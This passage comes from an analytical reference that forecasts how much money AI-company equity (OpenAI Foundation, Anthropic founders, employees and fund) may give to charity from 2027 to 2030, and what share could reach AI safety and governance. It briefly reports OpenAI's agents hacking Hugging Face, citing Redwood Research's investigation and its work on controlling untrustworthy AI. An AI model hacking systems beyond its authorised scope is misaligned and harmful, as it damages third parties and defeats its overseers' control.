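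She chose 10% because it lies between the average payout rates she gives for foundations (5% to 9%) and donor-advised funds (20% to 25%). Her upper case assumes that both companies double in value, which raises the yearly total to $74 billion, and that donors spend 15% a year because they are worried about AI, which raises it further to $111 billion. She rounds this to about $100 billion.

Figures published since May suggest that her Anthropic pools were too large for the valuation she used. The co-founders have promised about 8% of the company, counting stock options and similar rights, while her assumptions imply 10.4%. TechCrunch counts another 4.7% in employees' pledged shares and the company's match. At a valuation of $900 billion, the two pools would have been worth about $115 billion instead of $150 billion. Anthropic's value has since more than doubled, which matters more than this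 error.

The OpenAI pool is harder to check because the company has no public share price. Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March, after a funding round, which supports Ransohoff's estimate of $220 billion. But EconoTimes puts the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and Olson (2026) still valued the stake at about $130 billion in October 2026. The lower figures probably reflect older valuations. The $220 billion estimate could also be somewhat too high, because selling new shares to investors usually dilutes existing owners.

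Ransohoff called her calculation "napkin math" and described the result as *intended* spending. She warned that actual spending could be much lower if either company stumbled, donors were more cautious than she assumed, or donors couldn't find enough projects they liked.

Others have repeated the number without some of these warnings. One of the posts in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) gives $37 billion to $100 billion a year as possible philanthropic spending, but omits the word "intended". Pollard keeps that word but writes "at least $37 billion", although Ransohoff said the figure could be too high.

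Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving thinks her inputs, including the 10%, are reasonable as rough figures. In the Asterisk conversation, he put the total assets at perhaps $400 billion, but said the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure of $40 billion a year suggests. When Smith asked him how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each make their own choices (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

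### What the $156 billion includes

TechCrunch's estimate covers Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund ($80 billion), employees' pledged shares ($23 billion) and the company's match ($53 billion). It leaves out OpenAI and the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders, which would have added about $128 billion at the same price of $95 a share. Ransohoff couldn't have included the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced five months after her essay. The only money in both estimates is the employees' pool.

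It would therefore make little sense to multiply the $156 billion by Ransohoff's 10% payout rate or add it to her $370 billion. The fund is the largest part of TechCrunch's total, and Anthropic hasn't said when it will distribute any of it.

The total also changes every day with the share price. Canelakes recalculated it at $144 billion four days after TechCrunch published it, because the share price had fallen to $87.64. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 in the last week of November. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that they reached $124.17 on December 4 before dropping to $114.44 early in the session. In less than two weeks, the value of the same commitments rose from $122 billion to $204 billion, though nobody had promised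 or given any more shares.

The December 4 high was also 33 cents short of about $124.50, the price at which Anthropic's board may first add another 2% of the company to the fund. Those shares would be worth about $42 billion. Anthropic hasn't explained how it will measure the increase in value, so a brief spike might not count.

Market values reported in the press can also lead readers to underestimate what Anthropic's fund is worth. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.57 trillion on December 3, at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. Anthropic says its fund holds 5% of the company, but that percentage is based on about 16.9 billion shares, including shares that the company may issue later. Five percent of $1.57 trillion is $79 billion, but the fund's shares were worth $101 billion at that price.

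### Allardice's objection

Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, thinks forecasts like Ransohoff's are far too high. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), an essay from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, quotes him as sceptical "that $50 billion a year will move", because the very rich give only about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year, less than an eighth of her estimate.

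The objection applies to the co-founders, who still own their shares and can keep them. But the 1.2% is the share of their private wealth that people give away, and most of the $370 billion isn't private wealth. The $220 billion in OpenAI stock already belongs to a charity, and some of the employees' shares are already in donor-advised funds, so the payout rate is the relevant rate for that money.

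Still, Allardice's number could prove more accurate than his reasoning justifies. The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent its money more slowly than billionaires typically give theirs away. It approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026, a pace of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.7% of $220 billion. The foundation has only recently begun to make large grants, so this pace is a poor guide to 2030. But it means forecasters can't assume a charity will spend 5% or 10% just because it could afford to.

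Geneva Global agrees with Allardice and quotes Michael Kavate of Inside Philanthropy, who makes a similar point, also about private fortunes. Kavate could think of almost no major billionaires other than MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes a year.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna may be joining the list. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and the couple have supplied most of its money over the years. If they supply even half of this year's total, they will have given about a tenth of their fortune, which Transformer's comparisons in March imply is $10 billion. They would have given at that rate for only one year, after more than a decade of building up to it.

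### A separate rate for each pool

A better estimate applies the giving rate of the most similar donors to each of Ransohoff's pools. That rate is 5% for the OpenAI Foundation, as is typical of large foundations, and about 20% for the employees, close to the national rate for donor-advised funds. For the co-founders, it is Bridgespan's figure of 1.2% of private wealth.

| Pool, at May 2026 valuations | Assets | Yearly spending at 10% | Base rate | Yearly spending at the base rate |
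|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion | 5% | $11 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $90 billion | $9 billion | 1.2% | $1 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $6 billion | 20% | $12 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $37 billion | 6.5% on average | $24 billion |

The total falls by about a third, but its sources change much more. Half the money now comes from the employees, who hold the smallest pool, and very little from the co-founders, whose pledge has received most of the publicity.

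The forecast that employees will give $12 billion is probably too high, because it assumes a 20% payout. In the account-level study, donor-advised accounts above $10 million paid out an average of 11% a year, and large accounts are likely to hold most of Anthropic's money. At 11%, the employees' pool would give $6.6 billion. A 20% payout also uses up a fund unless new money or investment gains replace what it spends, so even if $12 billion were right for the first year, it would be too high for later years.

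Applying the 5% rate to the OpenAI Foundation assumes it will behave like a private foundation. It currently has no legal minimum payout, though Berger told Asterisk he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation and have to meet one. If it instead keeps giving at its 2026 pace, and the employees' funds pay out 11%, giving from all three pools would total only about $9 billion a year.

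The 1.2% rate used for the co-founders has the opposite problem, because it describes rich people in general, most of whom haven't pledged 80% of their wealth. The living Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 have given up to about 2.6% of their wealth a year. Applying that rate to the co-founders would add only about $1.3 billion to the total. One large transfer from them would change the total much more, but an average yearly rate can't predict it.

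### Whether belief in transformative AI speeds up giving

Rob Reich told Asterisk that Ransohoff's estimate might be a "radical overestimate" or a "radical underestimate". He argued that it could be too low because donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to spend the money before then.

That belief would justify payout rates close to Ransohoff's. Suppose a donor spends a fortune in equal yearly amounts while the unspent money earns 7% a year. The donor would have to spend 9.4% of the original sum each year to finish in 20 years, or 14.2% to finish in ten. Ransohoff's 10% and 15% are roughly what donors would spend if they acted on the two ends of Reich's range.

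They may not act on it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy probably also expects shares in a leading AI company to rise, which is a reason to wait before giving. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon have a stronger reason to hurry, since any money left afterwards might be useless.

There is little evidence on how such beliefs affect giving. The Anthropic employees who gave shares to donor-advised funds before the company listed were unusually willing to commit money early, though the match also gave them a strong incentive. Their early commitments don't show that they will make grants quickly.

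### How the money could be far smaller

An essay from Geneva Global compares the excitement about AI donors to earlier excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and Scott. Each brought charities money, but none transformed philanthropy as much as people had predicted. Geneva Global expects the new donors to behave much like earlier ones, because "humans are humans". This is the impression of someone with long experience in philanthropy, and it fits the record of giving rates.

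A fall in share prices would do more damage than ordinary delays in giving. Nearly all the money in these forecasts is stock in two AI companies, so bad news about AI could shrink all of it at once. People in effective altruism made the mistake of counting on a similar fortune in 2022. They spent a good deal of time planning very large projects for FTX's money, and few of those projects happened.

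Donors may also run short of recipients they want to fund. Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for 100 organisations the size of the charity evaluator GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a science-policy think tank. She argued that far fewer such organisations exist today. GiveDirectly, which can expand more easily than most charities because it hands out cash, estimates that it could use about $1 billion over the next 12 months.

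But a shortage of recipients wouldn't necessarily limit total giving to a few billion dollars. American charities already receive about $600 billion a year, and Ransohoff thinks they could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. Berger notes that the US government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid were about $40 billion, so donors could spend that much replacing the lost aid. The shortage limits donors more if they want to fund only new or unusually effective organisations.

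### 2027 to 2030 at current prices

Ransohoff's figures need updating, because Anthropic's share price has risen and the Public Benefit Fund now exists. At $114.44 a share, the price early on December 4, 2026, the four pools are worth about $563 billion. That includes $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, based on OpenAI's March valuation. At Ransohoff's 10% rate, giving would be about $56 billion a year.

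Applying the base rates to everything, with a 5% rate for the Public Benefit Fund, gives $36 billion a year. This is close to Ransohoff's original estimate, but only because higher share prices and the new fund happen to offset the lower payout rates.

Most of Anthropic's money can't arrive at once, however. The projection below makes the following assumptions:

- Both companies keep their current value, and money waiting to be granted earns nothing.
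- A third of the employees' pledged shares, with the match, goes into donor-advised funds in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029. The funds grant 20% of what they have available each year, but only 10% in 2027, because most employees have to wait until spring.
- The co-founders give 1.2% of their remaining pledged shares each year, and half that in 2027.
- The OpenAI Foundation pays out 5% a year from 2027. The Public Benefit Fund does the same from 2028, although Anthropic has promised no such rate or date.

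| Pool | Assets | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $11.0 billion | $10.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.4 billion | $41 billion |
| Employees and match | $92 billion | $3.1 billion | $11.6 billion | $15.4 billion | $12.3 billion | $42 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $97 billion | $0 | $4.8 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $14 billion |
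| Co-founders | $154 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $563 billion | $15.0 billion | $28.7 billion | $31.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $103 billion |

The average is about $26 billion a year in grants to all causes, equal to 4% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

The $11 billion for the OpenAI Foundation in 2027 is the least believable number in the table because it is about seven times the foundation's 2026 pace. If the foundation doubled its grants each year until it reached 5%, it would pay out $3 billion in 2027 and $6 billion in 2028. That would bring total giving to about $7 billion in 2027 and $92 billion over the four years.

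### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how far the four-year total moves from $103 billion.

| Input | Low case | Four-year total | High case | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | halves, to $57 | $72 billion | doubles, to $229 | $166 billion |
| Co-founders' giving | nothing | $97 billion | all promised shares go into funds at the end of 2027, which then pay out 20% a year | $172 billion |
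| OpenAI Foundation's payout | $1.5 billion a year | $69 billion | 10% a year | $138 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | halves | $83 billion | doubles | $144 billion |
| Payout from employees' funds | 11% a year | $87 billion | 30% a year | $118 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | nothing | $90 billion | 10% a year from 2028 | $116 billion |

Anthropic's share price affects the forecast most, with a range of $94 billion between the price halving and doubling over four years. Changes that large seem plausible, since the stock rose 68% from its low to its high in under two weeks. The range excludes any shares the board might add to the Public Benefit Fund if the price rises.

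The co-founders matter almost as much, but they could raise the total far more than they could lower it. The projection already assumes that they give very little, so the total would hardly fall if they gave nothing. If they handed over all the promised shares as soon as the lock-up ended, they could add about $69 billion by the end of 2030, provided the funds that received the shares made grants quickly. If the shares went to foundations paying out 5% a year instead, the increase would be only about $16 billion.

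The largest downside risk is that the OpenAI Foundation keeps giving at its 2026 pace, which would lower the forecast by $35 billion. Unlike the share price, that pace is a decision for one board.

The donors' combined choices affect the total a little more than the companies' values do. If both companies halve or double in value and everyone pays out at the assumed rates, the four-year total ranges from $52 billion to $207 billion. If the valuations stay the same and all four groups of donors follow their low or high cases, it ranges from $32 billion to $235 billion. Ransohoff's flat 10% a year, applied to today's $563 billion, gives $225 billion over the four years. Reaching that total at current valuations would require the donors to come close to their high cases in nearly every respect.

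### What people betting on it expect

Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, have been much more pessimistic. Manifold's *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money will have been* (2026) shows the odds they gave in May 2026 for how much Anthropic's founders, employees and matching programme will have donated in total.

| Donated by the end of 2030 | Odds |
|---|---|
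| Nothing | 6% |
| Less than $100 million | 12% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 14% |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | 16% |
| $3 billion to $10 billion | 23% |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | 16% |
| More than $30 billion | 13% |

The median is a little over $3 billion. The projection above gives $49 billion for the same donors, about fifteen times as much.

Much of the gap comes from the rules of the bet. Money in a foundation or donor-advised fund doesn't count until it reaches a charity, which is the right test for anyone interested in grants. But the question's creator must also be able to verify each donation, and donors often give privately. One trader's median guess was that $5 billion would reach charities but only $500 million would count. Another pointed out that 13 traders were too few to set reliable odds across seven ranges, and warned against using the odds for any decision.

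The odds are also out of date, because they predate the listing, when Anthropic was worth less than half of what it is now. The $5 billion guess comes from a discussion that valued the company at $380 billion. If it had risen in line with the share price, it would now be about $26 billion, roughly half of the projected $49 billion. If the employees' funds paid out 11% instead of 20%, the projection would fall to $32 billion, closing most of the remaining gap.

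Anyone checking these forecasts over the next year will have to separate new AI money from growth that was already under way. GiveWell has said its 2026 grants could approach $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving's grants are also rising quickly, but neither increase is evidence that Anthropic's employees have begun to give on a large scale. Announced commitments also often cover several years. The OpenAI Foundation's $60 million commitment to AI forecasting for small farmers in Asia and East Africa, for example, runs for three years, so counting it all as 2026 spending would overstate that year's grants.

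## How much would reach alignment and governance work

The $103 billion that the AI fortunes might grant between 2027 and 2030 includes grants to all causes. A middle estimate of AI safety's share is about $16 billion, or $4 billion a year, which is more than twice what the field receives now. Most of the donors haven't chosen recipients, though, and under reasonable guesses about what they will choose and how fast they will give, AI safety could receive anywhere from $3 billion to $74 billion over the four years.

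### What the field receives now

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, publishes the most detailed list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table shows its November figures for AI safety grants, with the six smallest funders combined.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
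| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total is probably a little high. Some money appears in two rows, as Manifund warns. For example, Dustin Moskovitz supplies much of Coefficient's money and also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had described only about $130 million of relevant grants. Adjusting for some of these problems lowers the total to about $1.7 billion. A forum estimate came to $1.6 billion, though it probably drew on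 much of the same public information.

Even $1.7 billion would be about three times the 2025 total. Most of the growth comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

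Those are commitments, and charities will receive part of the money later. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, covers two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. About half of the $2 billion Coefficient expected to give away in 2026 was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half has to cover biosecurity and animal welfare as well as AI, so Coefficient's cash payments for AI safety this year are probably well below $1 billion.

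Nobody publishes a clear breakdown of funding between technical and governance work. Coefficient's technical team made more than $140 million of grants in 2025, about a third of the $409 million in the table. Governance may have received much less. Subtracting the $351 million that Coefficient committed to technical work, security and field-building from the $409 million leaves $58 million, but the two totals come from different records and the public one omits some grants. The largest new grants have mostly gone to technical research. In July 2026 Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

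### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded so far

The OpenAI Foundation is the only one of the four new pools with a record of large grants, and most of those grants have nothing to do with alignment. Its three priority programmes are life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It has announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). It gave another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026) and joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to improve city services with AI.

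By late September its announced commitments came to $815 million. In June it had said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. If the $130 million comes on top of the $815 million, AI resilience accounts for about 14% of the combined total.

AI model safety is one of the resilience programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If the programme divided its money equally among them, model safety would get about 4% of the foundation's grants. But Manifund's guess of $250 million for 2026 would be 25% of the $1 billion the foundation promised for that year.

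The share could rise, because the foundation is recruiting a programme officer for AI model safety and in July hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. But as of November it had only three publicly named staff working on resilience and no way for AI safety groups to apply. It is also developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects, which will compete for the same money.

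### Anthropic's plans for its own fund

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund looks less promising for outside safety researchers. When Anthropic announced the fund, it said that research on AI safety and interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models) has commercial value and so belongs in the company, while the fund is for work that doesn't fit there. The only detailed example it gave was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which Anthropic has already committed $200 million.

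The company's other recent commitments are similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme will pay fellows to work at nonprofits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each. The company also has a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that covers health and education. According to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* (2026), Anthropic's half consists of staff support and Claude usage credits, so the company contributes no cash that a charity could spend elsewhere.

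The fund could still pay for some safety work. Anthropic has ruled out only lobbying and political giving, so a large donation to an alignment institute would fit the fund's terms. Nothing Anthropic has announced so far suggests that safety work is a priority for the fund.

### What Anthropic's people are likely to choose

The evidence that individual donors would give a large share to alignment and governance work is mostly about their friends, spouses and past statements. Transformer lists these connections. Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. A third, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference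 in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

These connections make AI safety grants more likely, but they don't show how large the share will be. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and 30 people are well under 1% of Anthropic's staff. Effective altruists also disagree about which causes to fund. Many give to global health, and a donor can keep the Giving What We Can pledge without giving anything to AI work.

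A better guide is what sympathetic donors have done with large sums. Coefficient, the main funder of AI safety, has worked in the field for about a decade, and its leaders think transformative AI may be only a few years away, yet it spent only about 40% of its money on the field in 2025. Some Anthropic employees will give a larger share to AI safety because they think about AI risk all day, but as a group they are unlikely to exceed Coefficient's share.

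One forum estimate, made before Anthropic listed, is lower. Its author guessed that the founders would spend 17% of their equity on good AI safety work and other staff 14% of theirs. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity and the author assumed that staff had pledged 65%, so both guesses imply that about 21% of the pledged money would go to such work. The author called the figures quick guesses, and the guess that staff own 24% of the company looks badly wrong. It implies that staff pledged nearly 16% of the company, but TechCrunch later counted 4.7%, including the company's match.

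That mistake inflates the dollar estimate more than the percentage. If only the most committed employees have pledged, the share going to AI safety may even exceed 21%. The estimate also counts only work that its author considers good. One commenter expects most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to fund uncontroversial safety research of the kind AI companies already do. Those grants would still count as AI safety funding in Manifund's list.

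Global health is probably the strongest competitor for this money. Its charities can show a busy donor decades of evidence, and some can take very large gifts with little preparation. Animal welfare also has supporters in this group, and work on farmed animals receives only perhaps $250 million a year from all donors. If the employees' funds gave it 5% of the $42 billion they might grant over four years, that funding would roughly triple. A donor who hears that AI safety already has more money than it can use may see such a small cause as a better use of their money.

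### Political money is separate

Anthropic and its staff also fund political work on AI policy. This isn't charity, and the totals here exclude it. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action support candidates and campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic lists the aims as transparency rules for AI developers, export controls on chips, and targeted regulation of the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. It also doesn't want Congress to override state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to four candidates, according to Transformer.

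Such sums could affect AI governance more than research grants of the same size. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't give to campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, which leaves gaps that individuals can fill. Some people in effective altruism now advise small donors to fund lobbying groups instead of AI safety research. But donors have to use money that isn't already in a foundation or donor-advised fund. Employees who put most of their shares into such funds to get Anthropic's match can't spend those shares on elections.

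### Whether the field could spend it

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money its organisations can spend in a year without a large fall in the value of what it buys. In AI safety, people most often mention a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. According to one forum count, 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

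The funders in Manifund's list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including support staff, and expect to move about $13 million per staff member in 2026. At that rate, another $4 billion a year would need some 300 more people. Coefficient's technical team made $140 million of grants in 2025 and had three grant investigators by the end of the year, or about $47 million per investigator. At that rate, the same increase would need fewer than 90 more investigators.

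Good projects don't seem to have run out so far. Coefficient's technical team roughly tripled in size over a year, its grants rose from $40 million to $140 million, and a staff member judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. But the funder was assessing its own grants, and the effects of most of them won't be clear for years. Many small projects still go unfunded, which is some further evidence that good ones remain. A Manifund initiative with $1 million to give away got 581 applications and funded 33.

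Some people doubt that evaluators are the problem. A writer who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups want other donors, some were waiting for a review, and others could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard. The last group matters most for new donors, because a less demanding funder could support these organisations and so move money much faster.

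In 2026 twelve part-time recommenders helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund distribute $63 million in 115 grants. The fund had forecast $14 million to $28 million. The head of the organisation that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

Funders can also make larger grants and review them less. Coefficient now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Its Project Tailwind offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This gets money out quickly, but a new organisation still has to hire people, and experienced alignment researchers are scarce.

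Much more money could go to computing power. If AI systems come to do most safety research, a nonprofit could fund research by renting chips, without recruiting thousands of scientists. The forum estimate suggests that this could make good use of tens of billions of dollars, but it also acknowledges that little work has gone into the idea and that safety groups might not be able to buy computing power when they need it. For the next year or two, the supply of people remains the tighter limit.

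### Groups that refuse the money

Some organisations that could use the money well won't take it. METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. In practice it has usually been stricter, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. So does the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and several others have published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

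When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, they now give the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient can then fund AI policy without a stake in companies that the policy would affect, and any profits pay for bed nets.

Donors can partly make up for refusals by rearranging who funds what. If Anthropic employees take over funding an alignment institute that accepts their money, its previous donors can give more to METR. This works only while enough donors have no connection to the labs. If AI shareholders come to supply three-quarters of the field's money, every group that needs to look independent will have to share the remaining quarter.

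### Whether donors will fund their critics

Conflicts of interest could also affect which groups receive offers. Transformer quotes a commenter who expects people in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, money will go to research that makes Anthropic look responsible, and little will reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI.

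This can happen even when donors are sincere. People who believed that Anthropic was making the world more dangerous would mostly not work there, so its shareholders will tend to prefer technical research to campaigns for a halt. Karnofsky, for example, has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. He has also written that employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a charity that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff could feel pressure even if it owns no shares.

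Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that it is willing to help build ways to check that every developer complies. Some of its donors may therefore fund research on how a pause could work. They seem much less likely to fund people who want to shut Anthropic down even if its competitors keep operating.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, worries about people paying for their own accountability. But he told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about AI company employees using their money to improve their industry, because they know it better than anyone. Employees know which safety problems their colleagues neglect and which evaluations a company could easily pass without being safe. That expertise is more useful for choosing technical projects than for deciding how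 strictly governments should regulate the employees' own company, so governance work will need other donors more than alignment research does.

Many employees may also let someone else choose their grants. People who advise them say that most would rather pick a fund they trust than judge individual charities. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving reports directing more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. If new donors also give through Coefficient, one organisation's views will shape even more of the field. Employees' interests might then have less influence on their grants, but fewer people would be able to correct Coefficient's mistakes.

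### One share price behind many donors

Having several donors gives charities little protection if those donors all own the same shares, and AI safety is moving towards relying on such donors. TNW warns that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. For example, Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after they hacked the AI company Hugging Face, runs on philanthropic grants. Those grants now come mainly from a Facebook fortune, but the next ones may come from AI shares.

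In the middle estimate, new donors would grant about $4.5 billion for AI safety in 2028, compared with $1.7 billion from existing donors if their giving stays flat. If Anthropic and OpenAI shares lost half their value beforehand, new donors would grant about $2.2 billion less, and the field's income would fall by 36% even if nobody changed their mind about AI safety.

Existing donors might cut back at the same time. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fall in AI shares would probably pull down other technology stocks too, and a drop in technology stocks shrank Moskovitz's fortune in 2022.

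TNW adds that the money would shrink just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. If they fell after a serious accident or a scandal, the field would need more money at a time when it had less. But if investors sold because AI progress had stalled, there would be more time to solve the problems, and a smaller budget would do less harm.

Donors can remove much of this risk by selling shares soon after the shares reach a foundation or fund, though they would then miss any later rise. An employee who expects Anthropic's value to multiply may be reluctant to sell, but their salary, remaining shares and favourite charities all depend on the company already.

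### Three shares of three totals

The estimate below is this reference's own. It applies the following assumed shares for AI safety to the low, central and high projections of total giving for 2027 to 2030, at December 2026 share prices.

| Pool | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic's employees and match | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 10% | 25% | 40% |
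| Public Benefit Fund | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The foundation's range is based on its grants so far. For employees and co-founders, the high share is Coefficient's 40%. The middle share is slightly above the forum estimate of 21%, because that estimate leaves out work its author thinks is poor. The low share is for a case where most donors prefer global health or causes nobody has predicted. The Public Benefit Fund's shares are based almost entirely on one announcement.

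| Total giving, all causes | With low shares | With middle shares | With high shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| $103 billion | $6.5 billion | $16.5 billion | $31.1 billion |
| $235 billion | $16.2 billion | $41.1 billion | $74.4 billion |

The middle figure, $16.5 billion, is $4.1 billion a year, or 2.4 times present funding. Even the lowest figure would add about $700 million a year, more than the whole field received in 2025. Employees and the company's match provide nearly two-thirds of the $16.5 billion. The co-founders provide less than a tenth, because the central projection assumes that they give at the usual rate for very rich people.

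Little of the money will come soon. With the middle shares, AI safety would receive about $2.1 billion of new money in 2027, and half of that depends on the OpenAI Foundation suddenly paying out 5% of its assets. If the foundation increases its grants more slowly, to $3 billion for all causes that year, AI safety would receive $1.3 billion.

The highest figures in the table are also more than the field could use well by 2030. The field has recently grown by about 60% a year, according to the same forum estimate that put 2026 funding at $1.6 billion. If organisations kept growing at that rate from $1.7 billion, they could spend about $25 billion between 2027 and 2030. At their present pace, existing donors would supply about $7 billion, leaving room for $18 billion from new donors. The middle estimate just fits within that $18 billion. With $41 billion or more, donors would have to buy a great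 deal of computing power, lower their standards or leave money in their funds.

### The case for giving before the wave

These forecasts affect what other donors should do now. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman argued that people who share the outlook of Anthropic's donors should give sooner. He normally gives half of his income and was considering using his savings to give more.

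In Kaufman's example, other people give a cause $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it equally between the years. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%. Kaufman thinks it would do more good now, especially if it helps organisations prepare to use the later money. He regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, before Coefficient began to fund it.

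The same reasoning applies to the whole field. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much the field already has. With $1.7 billion a year now and $6.2 billion in 2028, a dollar today does about 3.6 times as much good as a dollar then. A donor who waits two years and earns 7% a year has $1.14 to give for each dollar held back, far less than the $3.60 or so needed to do as much good. If the new money never arrives, a donor who gave early loses only the extra 14 cents per dollar. On these assumptions, giving now is better as long as the chance of the new money arriving is above about 17%.

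This simple calculation leaves out the possibility that donors will know much more in 2028 about which research works. It also fits small donors better than large ones, whose own giving would lower the value of an extra dollar. And part of the opportunity has gone, because the field's funding tripled in the year after Kaufman wrote. Still, Coefficient Giving has reached the same conclusion with far more money at stake. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

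### Expanding in ways that can be undone

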